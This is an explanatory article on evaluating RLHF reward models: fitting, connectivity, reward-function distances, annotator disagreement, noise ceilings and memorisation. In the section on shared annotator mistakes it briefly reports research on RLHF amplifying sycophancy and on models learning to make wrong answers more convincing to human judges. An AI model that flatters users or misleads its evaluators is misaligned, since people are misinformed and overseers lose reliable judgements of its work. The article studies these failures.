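The fit puts B first, although A wins the majority in both of its comparisons. When all pairs are equally common, minimising the loss ranks responses by their average share of wins, which is 64% for B and 60% for A. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this ranking matches the Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking. The fitted order has a pairwise accuracy of 63%, while the true order would have 69%, so log-loss and accuracy also favour different models here.

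The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If 80% of the comparisons were between A and B, with 10% for each of the other two pairs, A's fitted score would be 0.31 higher than B's. The reward model would rank the two responses the other way round, even though people's preferences were the same.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores fit the true preferences, training approaches the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from them. They tested this on artificial data with 16 possible responses. When the preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 points with 131,072. When the preferences didn't fit, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining difference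 came from the preferences that no scores could express.

Xing also looked for inconsistency in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise would explain. So real preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but the departures in log-odds may be too small to reverse a majority or change which response scores highest.

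### Margin and connectivity

Even when scores can represent the preferences exactly, a reward model has to learn those scores from a limited number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how accurately the model can order new pairs.

The margin is the difference between the true scores of two responses. If the model's error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, the model ranks the two responses correctly. An error of 0.5 can reverse the order of two responses whose scores are 0.2 apart, but not two whose scores are 3 apart.

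Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores that matter in the test. It is the smallest value of a ratio that can be computed for any two score functions the network could learn. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between their predicted score differences on the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two functions over the test responses to each prompt. Connectivity is low when two reward models can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree widely on the test responses.

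In the example with A, B and C, two reward models that differ only in *c* make identical predictions on the training pairs but score C differently. The ratio is zero, so the connectivity is also zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that is inversely proportional to the connectivity, so here the bound is infinite. With higher connectivity, the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

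In their experiments with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and sometimes poor even when it was high. Choosing losing responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. When the margins were small, the model ordered the responses poorly however well the comparisons connected them.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. Each model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with a stronger reward model supplying the labels:

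| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, had large margins but low connectivity to the test. SHP had smaller margins and did better. UltraFeedback had large margins and fairly high connectivity, and did best, but it had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same source. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beat HH-RLHF despite lower values on both measures. Still, connectivity depends on the comparisons and the network rather than on the labels, so a developer can estimate it before paying anyone to choose between responses.

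### Which differences between scores matter

Some of what comparisons leave open is harmless. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so it affects neither the loss nor the response that best-of-N sampling picks. In RLHF, it raises every policy's average reward by the same amount, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

The same change can be harmful when rewards add up over a varying number of steps, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns that loss into a gain of 1 point, so the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between pieces of behaviour of equal length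 can't reveal the error, because the added amounts cancel out. A reward model that gives each whole response a single score avoids this problem.

Other changes don't affect pairwise accuracy but do alter what a policy should do. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If winning is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. The order of outcomes is win, safe, lose in both cases, so two reward models that differ only in the value of winning have the same accuracy on any test set.

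A chatbot faces a similar choice when it can either guess an answer or admit that it doesn't know. If we divide the rewards in the example by ten and people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they prefer a correct guess to an admission of ignorance in 75.0% of labels when the guess is worth 1.1, and in 71.1% when it is worth 0.9. Log-loss can distinguish these cases, but using the wrong value raises the loss on that pair by only about 0.004 nats. Detecting that difference with any confidence would take about 2,000 labels for the pair.

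Log-loss is even less informative about the strength of lopsided preferences. If the model puts two equal responses 2 points apart, the loss rises by 0.43 nats. The same 2-point error raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats if the responses are truly 5 points apart and the model puts them 7 apart, because people choose the better response more than 99% of the time at either gap.

This table summarises the effect of changing the scores for one prompt:

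| Change | Pairwise accuracy | Log-loss | Best-of-N choice | RLHF with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all scores | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all scores by a positive number | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Stretch some gaps, keeping the order | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Change the score of a response nobody compared | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |

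*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to decide which changes to a reward function matter. It first groups together reward functions that would produce the same data, even if the data were unlimited. No learning method can distinguish between members of the same group using the data alone. The paper then groups reward functions a second way, putting together those that lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if every group in the first set fits entirely within a group in the second.

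For best-of-N sampling, the data therefore only have to determine the order of the responses. A policy that faces uncertain outcomes also needs the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, as the gamble shows. RLHF with a penalty needs the absolute sizes of those gaps.

Skalse and colleagues show that inconsistent human choices can reveal more than perfectly reliable ones. If everyone always picked the better response, unlimited comparisons would reveal the order of the responses but generally not the size of the gaps between them. If people make mistakes more often when two responses are close in value, the frequency of mistakes reveals how close they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the errors are logistic and the comparisons cover every possible piece of behaviour, the data determine the reward of every possible step exactly.

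That result requires every pair to occur many times and depends heavily on errors following the logistic formula. Neither condition is realistic for chatbot responses. Skalse and colleagues also note that good results aren't guaranteed when the reward function is used in situations very different from those in the data. Its scores in those situations depend mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to extend patterns in one way rather than another.

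### Distances between reward functions

A developer with the true reward function could compare it directly with the learned one, but a useful measure of distance must first remove harmless differences such as scale. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes its values but leaves the best policy unchanged, so simply subtracting one function from the other would be misleading. Subtraction can also give a small difference between two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders, if their values are tiny.

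*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC is designed for tasks with many steps, such as moving through a maze. In these tasks, a designer can add a bonus for entering a place and subtract it on leaving, which researchers call potential shaping. These changes cancel over a complete journey, except for an amount set by the starting point, so they don't affect which behaviour is best.

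EPIC first adjusts each reward by the average rewards available from the states before and after the step, which removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Added constants and positive rescaling don't change the correlation, so these harmless differences don't affect the distance either.

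For a chatbot response that receives a single score, with no later steps to consider, the first stage only has to subtract the average score for each prompt. Suppose the true scores of responses A, B and C are 1.10, 0 and −1.10, and a reward model gives them 1.10, 0 and 2.20. The model is wrong only about C. If the evaluator leaves C out of the coverage distribution, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, so the error goes undetected. If the distribution contains all three equally often, the correlation is −0.5 and the distance is 0.87.

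Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. The limit is proportional to the distance times a number *K*. For every step, *K* must be at least the step's frequency under either policy divided by its frequency in the coverage distribution. If the trained policy gave some response half the time, and the coverage distribution contained it once in a million samples, *K* would have to be at least 500,000, and the guarantee would be useless unless the distance was extremely small.

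They demonstrated the problem with a reward function called Mirage, which they built to pass such tests despite being wrong. In a simulated maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot, so with coverage from random movement, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward function learned from preferences. But a policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for one trained on the learned reward and −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 when the coverage mixed random movement with an expert's.

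Broader coverage can cause errors too. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC's adjustment uses a learned reward function's values outside its training distribution, where they may be inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, accounts for how actions lead from one situation to another.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances with stronger guarantees. STARC first removes potential shaping and one other harmless difference, which is how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes. Moving reward between outcomes doesn't affect any policy if the action's average reward stays the same. STARC then divides each reward function by a measure of its size and calculates the distance between the results.

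A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds regret from above and below. When switching from one policy to another raises the learned reward, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst achievable true reward. At least one such switch loses at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC lacks both guarantees. Its upper bound depends on the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when all policies achieve nearly the same total, and it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank every policy identically.

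In the example with three responses, subtracting the average from each set of scores leaves the true and learned scores as vectors 120 degrees apart, and STARC distances essentially measure that angle. Changing from A, the best response, to C, the worst, increases the learned reward but loses the entire available range of true reward.

Skalse and colleagues compared STARC with the earlier distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. The researchers could calculate regret because the environments were so small. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so any distance between its reward functions has to be estimated from a sample of responses.

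Each of these distances also requires two reward functions, and for human preferences the true one is unavailable. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the truth is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data and measuring other reward models against it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the truth. Estimating the first distance requires no new labels. The second is as hard to establish as any other reward model's distance from the truth, and the evidence for it has to come from human judgements.

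## Human judgements as the answer key

In a perplexity test, the next token is correct because someone wrote it. A preference label likewise records what someone chose, but developers want a reward model to recognise the better response, and people don't always choose it. The annotator (the person who gives the label) may choose the wrong response by accident, have a taste that others don't share, or make a mistake that most people would make.

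Asking the same annotator again can reveal slips, and asking other people can reveal differences in taste. Finding a mistake that everyone makes requires an independent check of the facts.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

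Suppose each choice differs from the person's settled preference with probability *e*, independently of the other choice. The two choices then match with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which equals 68% when *e* is 20%. The 20% is a rough estimate, because the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 points, and because some participants may really have changed their minds.

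### Disagreement between people

Experts disagree even when they take their time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and spent an average of over an hour on each comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found almost the same rate, 71.4%, in 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts. Agreement varied by topic. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

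Such figures depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and named opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them called a tie.

Measured agreement between annotators depends partly on what researchers discard. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, close to perfect agreement, for a dataset of about 40,000 pairs. The researchers collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. The earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation.

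Many datasets keep only one label per pair, so they can't show disagreement. MultiPref is an exception, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties as a separate verdict. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

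That isn't enough to show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Even if there were no ties and every annotator picked the wrong side at random 18% of the time, some disagreement between the groups would remain. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time.

The six models that wrote MultiPref's responses rank in the same order under expert and crowdworker labels. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching from one set of labels to the other would change the ranking 86% of the time. A ranking of models averages over thousands of pairs, so many disagreements between the two groups cancel out, but a reward model trains on the individual labels.

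### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, annotators were divided on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one pair:

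| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the response | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model could do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
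| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. It is reasonable to prefer either response in both cases. Classifying the causes also required judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they did it independently (kappa was just under 0.6).

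Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models and measured their confidence in the responses they scored higher. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the higher-scoring response an average winning probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model became less confident overall but still didn't distinguish the pairs people disagreed on. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only slightly lower for divided pairs.

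If a reward model's scores reflected disagreement among raters, the two scores in a pair would tend to be closer when raters disagreed about it than when they agreed. Given one random pair of each kind, guessing that the pair with closer scores is the one raters disagreed about should then be right more than half the time. For ordinary reward models, this guess was right 40% to 49% of the time. For models trained to predict a whole distribution of ratings, it was right 58% to 65% of the time. Their pairwise accuracy was about the same as that of ordinary models, so a developer who measured only pairwise accuracy would have no reason to choose them.

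### Mistakes that annotators share

People can also agree on the wrong answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared responses that varied in assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness affected which errors they reported. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

Another shared mistake is to favour a response that agrees with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how such a bias passes from the labels into the learned reward.

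Suppose 60% of annotators choose a response that confirms a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the confirming response scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. A reward model that scores the correction higher will match only 40% of the labels for such pairs, while one that scores the confirmation higher will match 60%. If these pairs make up a tenth of the test set and the two models are otherwise identical, the more truthful model's pairwise accuracy will be 2 points lower.

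Collecting more votes doesn't correct a mistake that most voters share. In an experiment from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a model's answers to questions were correct. They were wrong 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards, because the model's wrong answers had become more convincing. If each person has a 41.5% chance of judging an answer correctly, independently of the others, a majority vote of three people will be right only 37% of the time.

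### The noise ceiling

Random error is easier to allow for. Suppose it flips 25% of the labels in a test set. A perfect reward model then matches 75% of them, which is the noise ceiling. A model that is right about 90% of pairs matches

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%,

because a wrong prediction agrees with a flipped label. In general, measured accuracy is 25% plus half the true accuracy, so ten points of real difference shrink to five.

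With 1,000 test pairs, each of these accuracies has a margin of error of almost 3 points. If the two models are tested on different sets of 1,000 pairs, the margin for the gap between them is about 4 points, so a five-point gap barely exceeds it. Testing both models on the same pairs cuts the margin to about 2 points.

Most competing models are much closer than that. Suppose one model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than another, and their predictions differ on 20% of pairs. With perfect labels, the gap reaches twice its standard error at about 2,000 pairs. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it takes about 8,000.

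Published test sets are often much smaller. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a reward model predicted the human choice in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 74.2% of 376 general pairs. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The same model was correct on 73.9% of 195 coding pairs and 71.5% of 200 miscellaneous pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

Researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate between annotators as the noise ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does this with its 71.4%, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But two annotators can disagree because either one made an error, while a perfect model disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator made one. *TripScore* (2025) gives a formula for recovering an annotator's reliability from the agreement rate. With two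 options, it reduces to

reliability = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If two annotators agree 71.4% of the time, a perfect model would match 83% of individual labels and 92% of the majority votes of three annotators.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. At the other extreme, everyone might agree on 43% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two annotators would still agree 71.4% of the time, but no model could match more than 71.4% of labels, whether they came from individual annotators or a majority vote. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model at 65.7% is near its ceiling or far below it.

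Several votes per pair help narrow this range. *TASTE* (2026), which compares graphic designs using five raters per pair, estimates that a predictor would score 76.7% if it always matched clear majorities but guessed on pairs where the raters split three to two. The paper treats any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

Many models getting stuck at the same level is weaker evidence of a ceiling. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on the HH-RLHF preference data. None exceeded 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality where chance is 0.5. Adding four simple features, including response length and a toxicity score, raised the best result to 0.84.

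### The cost of more labels

A comparison between two responses carries at most one bit, and if random error flips a quarter of labels, each label carries only 0.19 bits about the true preference. A page of text provides several hundred scored tokens for measuring perplexity, though it is worth fewer separate tests than that because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes a 2016 talk in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun criticised reinforcement learning for having much sparser rewards than learning from unlabelled data. GDPval-style comparisons each take an expert more than an hour, so 1,000 labels would take over 1,000 hours.

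Developers can reduce label noise by asking several people about each pair. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time, and the majority of five 90%. But if the goal is only to rank two reward models, a developer who can afford 3,000 labels does better to label 3,000 pairs once than 1,000 pairs three times, because the extra pairs reduce sampling error by more than the extra votes reduce label noise. Repeated labels are still necessary for measuring how much people disagree.

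Dropping the pairs on which people disagree is easier, but it changes what the test measures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where the user had called one answer "much better", because the other labels were unreliable. Its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model judges close calls. Developers also need it to get those right when it chooses among similar responses.

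### Predicting the split

Text is noisy too, because no model can predict every writer's next word. But a language model should learn this variation, and its perplexity is lowest when its probabilities match how often writers choose each word.

Log-loss on preferences can work the same way, because it is lowest for a reward model that predicts the share of people who prefer each response. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how well a model predicts that share, since it treats a narrow majority the same as a near-unanimous one.

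Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models together so that the share of models favouring a response matches the share of annotators who favour it. Training a separate policy on each reward model can then produce a set of policies that reflects a range of views. Halpern and colleagues point out that one can't identify groups of annotators from these shares, because infinitely many mixtures of opinion would produce the same votes.

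With few annotators, even the share of people who prefer each response is uncertain. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, four annotators will choose A unanimously 24% of the time. It's also unclear from the votes whether annotators disagree or make mistakes. An 80% share for A could mean that a fifth of people really prefer B, or that everyone prefers A but picks the wrong response a fifth of the time. In the second case, a reward model that reproduces the mistakes underestimates how much better A is, whereas a language model that reproduces typing errors at their natural rate is predicting text correctly.

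A single score per response also records disagreement between people poorly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. A 60–40 vote produces a gap of 0.41 whether the responses are almost equally good or two groups have strong and opposite preferences.

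A reward model can instead predict an average score and a spread for each response. But doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either. Fang and colleagues solved this by adding two labels per response, which record whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. They obtained these labels from other reward models and language-model judges.

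### Checkable and model-made labels

Annotators agree far more often when the question has a factual answer. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, asked three raters whether each piece of work met specific requirements, such as a correct calculated value or a required field. Two raters agreed 99.8% of the time, by the same measure GDPval used. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time when deciding which of two pieces of work was better overall.

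Labels from checks like these remove most of the noise and also protect against shared mistakes. Shapira and colleagues note that if a test of correctness rewards a wrong answer, the test is faulty and someone can repair it. By contrast, a reward model that gives high scores to a popular mistake may be fitting its data perfectly. The drawback of these labels is that they measure correctness instead of human preference. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no simple check can assess.

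Labels from a language model are cheap and can be collected for any task. They are also more consistent than human labels. *TaP* (2025) reported agreement above 90% between language models and nearly 80% between people, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* reported 82.0% and 44.0%. A test set with such labels has a high noise ceiling, but reaching it only shows that the reward model has learned to imitate the language model that supplied the labels.

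A judge can be consistent but inaccurate if it makes the same mistake every time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) warns of this after finding that a language model repeated its own assessments of research papers more reliably than people repeated theirs. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Judges can also be inconsistent in ways that a single run doesn't reveal. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, three language models reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs.

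Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The language models tested matched the human labels in only 70% to 74% of cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used users' own choices as the answer key. A language model given their personal information predicted those choices only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than they did.

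## Telling learned preferences from memorised comparisons

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can do well on held-out pairs without having learned what makes a response better. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with preference in the data but isn't the reason for it. Length is the best-known example. If people tend to pick the more thorough answer, and thorough answers tend to be longer, a model that only counts words will agree with many of their choices.

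Three hypothetical reward models are trained on the same data. The first memorises every training pair and picks at random on all others. The second always scores the longer response higher, which matches 65% of the labels. The third always scores the better response higher, but it matches only 75% of the labels because a quarter of them are wrong.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Random held-out pairs | New pairs of equal length |
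|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers its training pairs | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers the longer response | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Recognises the better response | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A random held-out split detects a model that has only memorised comparisons, because its accuracy falls by half. A model that only counts words keeps its accuracy, because length predicts the labels equally well in the training and held-out sets. Real reward models probably combine memorisation, word counting and learned preferences, so a held-out accuracy of 70% could come from many different mixtures.

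Shortcuts are less of a problem for language models, because any regularity that helps predict the next token is part of the task. Encyclopaedia articles often begin with the name of their subject, and learning this pattern helps a model predict them. A preference for long answers also helps a reward model predict labels, but it may not help a developer who wants better answers.

### Stricter ways to split the data

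A random split can miss memorisation if it assigns pairs one at a time. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, a user rates up to four responses to the same prompt, which gives up to six pairs. If A beats B and B beats C in the training data, a model that has memorised a score for each response will also rank A above C, even if that pair was held out. The simplest remedy is to keep all the pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split.

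Developers can also hold out larger groups of pairs:

| What the split keeps separate | What stops helping on the test | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Memory of the exact pair | Memory of the same responses in other pairs |
| Prompts | Memory of responses to that prompt | Knowledge of an annotator's tastes |
| Annotators | Knowledge of an annotator's tastes | Recognising which model wrote a response |
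| Response-writing models | Familiarity with those models' styles | Habits specific to a subject |
| Domains, such as chat or code | Habits specific to a subject | Traces of how the project collected its data |
| Datasets | Traces of how the project collected its data | Shortcuts common to most datasets, such as length |

The order is approximate, because a stricter split doesn't always hold out everything a weaker one does. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, about 2% of conversations start from a ready-made prompt, so different users can respond to the same one. Holding out some of those users still leaves their prompts in the training data.

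A drop in accuracy on a new dataset is also hard to interpret. The new annotators may want something different, in which case a reward model can fail without having used any shortcut. Or the training comparisons may do little to determine the new responses' scores, which connectivity can help show. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from the same starting model on two datasets, Tulu and Skywork, and tested them on a third collection. The best Tulu-trained model scored 74.3% at detecting factual errors and 71.3% at recognising on-topic answers. The best Skywork-trained model scored 62.9% and 93.7%. A developer who tested only one of these abilities could be misled about which dataset was better overall.

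Some biases persist even when the preference data contain no responses from a particular model. Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours text from the language model it was built from. They had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked their own family's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did.

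### What reward models memorise

To find out whether a reward model has memorised a pair, one can train it with and without that pair and compare the predictions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this for two preference datasets. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a pair as

average P(preferred response wins), pair in training − average P(preferred response wins), pair held out.

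Each average covers several reward models trained on different subsets of the data. If the models give the preferred response an average probability of 0.95 when they have trained on the pair and 0.35 when they haven't, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.60. They get this pair right only because they have seen it. A pair with averages of 0.97 and 0.93 has a counterfactual memorisation of 0.04, because the models predict it correctly either way. But a pair with averages of 0.52 and 0.48 also has a counterfactual memorisation of 0.04, although the models have learned almost nothing about it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse the two averages as well as the difference.

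Their PRISM data contain 57,900 pairs of responses from 21 language models, and users rated the responses from 1 to 100. Their other dataset, COMMUNITY, is an English-language subset of Community Alignment with 137,000 pairs. Users in India and the United States picked the best of four responses, all from Llama 3.3 70B.

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They kept each user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes from that person's other choices. They also rearranged the subsets until no two users were held out together more than three times.

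The reward models started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains added ones, here about 2% of the total. Training made three passes over the data. Held-out accuracy was highest after the first pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after the third. Training loss dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass, which suggests that the models had memorised pairs from the previous one.

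Most pairs were easy for the models whether or not they had trained on them, and high counterfactual memorisation was rare. To see which pairs needed memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They used a small neural network to predict each pair's counterfactual memorisation from these features. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features, indicated how much each feature mattered. The network explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

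#### Easy pairs

Counterfactual memorisation was higher for pairs on which people had a strong preference. When a PRISM user gave two responses very different ratings, training on the pair greatly improved the models' predictions for it. On held-out pairs, the size of the rating gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misallocation. They think an ideal reward model would apply general rules to the obvious cases and memorise only the close calls.

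The training loss for PRISM included the rating gap, which could also explain the result there. COMMUNITY's users didn't rate responses, so its loss had no such term, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers estimated the gap from cases where several people had seen the same responses. Memorising close calls might not be an improvement, because their labels are the least reliable and a model that memorised them would memorise many accidental choices.

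#### Traces of how the data were collected

On PRISM, the best predictor of counterfactual memorisation was which models had written the two responses. The reward models weren't given the models' names, but they could learn each model's style. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as the users did, with a Kendall's tau between 0.81 and 0.85. When users preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did somewhat worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't.

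Favouring popular models is a reasonable strategy on PRISM because better models tend to write better responses, and it raises accuracy on a random held-out test. But in best-of-N sampling and RLHF, the reward model usually compares responses from a single policy, so knowing which models are popular is of little use. In the PRISM experiment, the reward models did worse when both responses came from the same model.

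COMMUNITY has only one response-writing model, so reward models can't use this shortcut. They still did unusually badly on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, who make up about 14% of the total. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the subjects they discussed. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people, and the paper concludes that the reward models had memorised traces of that wave. The evidence for this is weaker than for model identity, because the reward models would also have trouble predicting these users' unseen choices if the users liked different answers.

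#### Length and compliance

The reward models relied too heavily on a few simple features when they scored new pairs. They favoured longer and more complex responses, so they predicted unseen pairs well when such a response won. They often had to memorise pairs in which the shorter response won. They also favoured answers over refusals, and had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the refusal.

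A separate analysis supports the result for length. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal representation into a small set of features, and had GPT-5 describe the features. On PRISM, the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorisation typically had a very short winning response, sometimes a single word. Pairs that the models predicted only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on them, often involved divisive political subjects. The features for COMMUNITY were much harder to tell apart.

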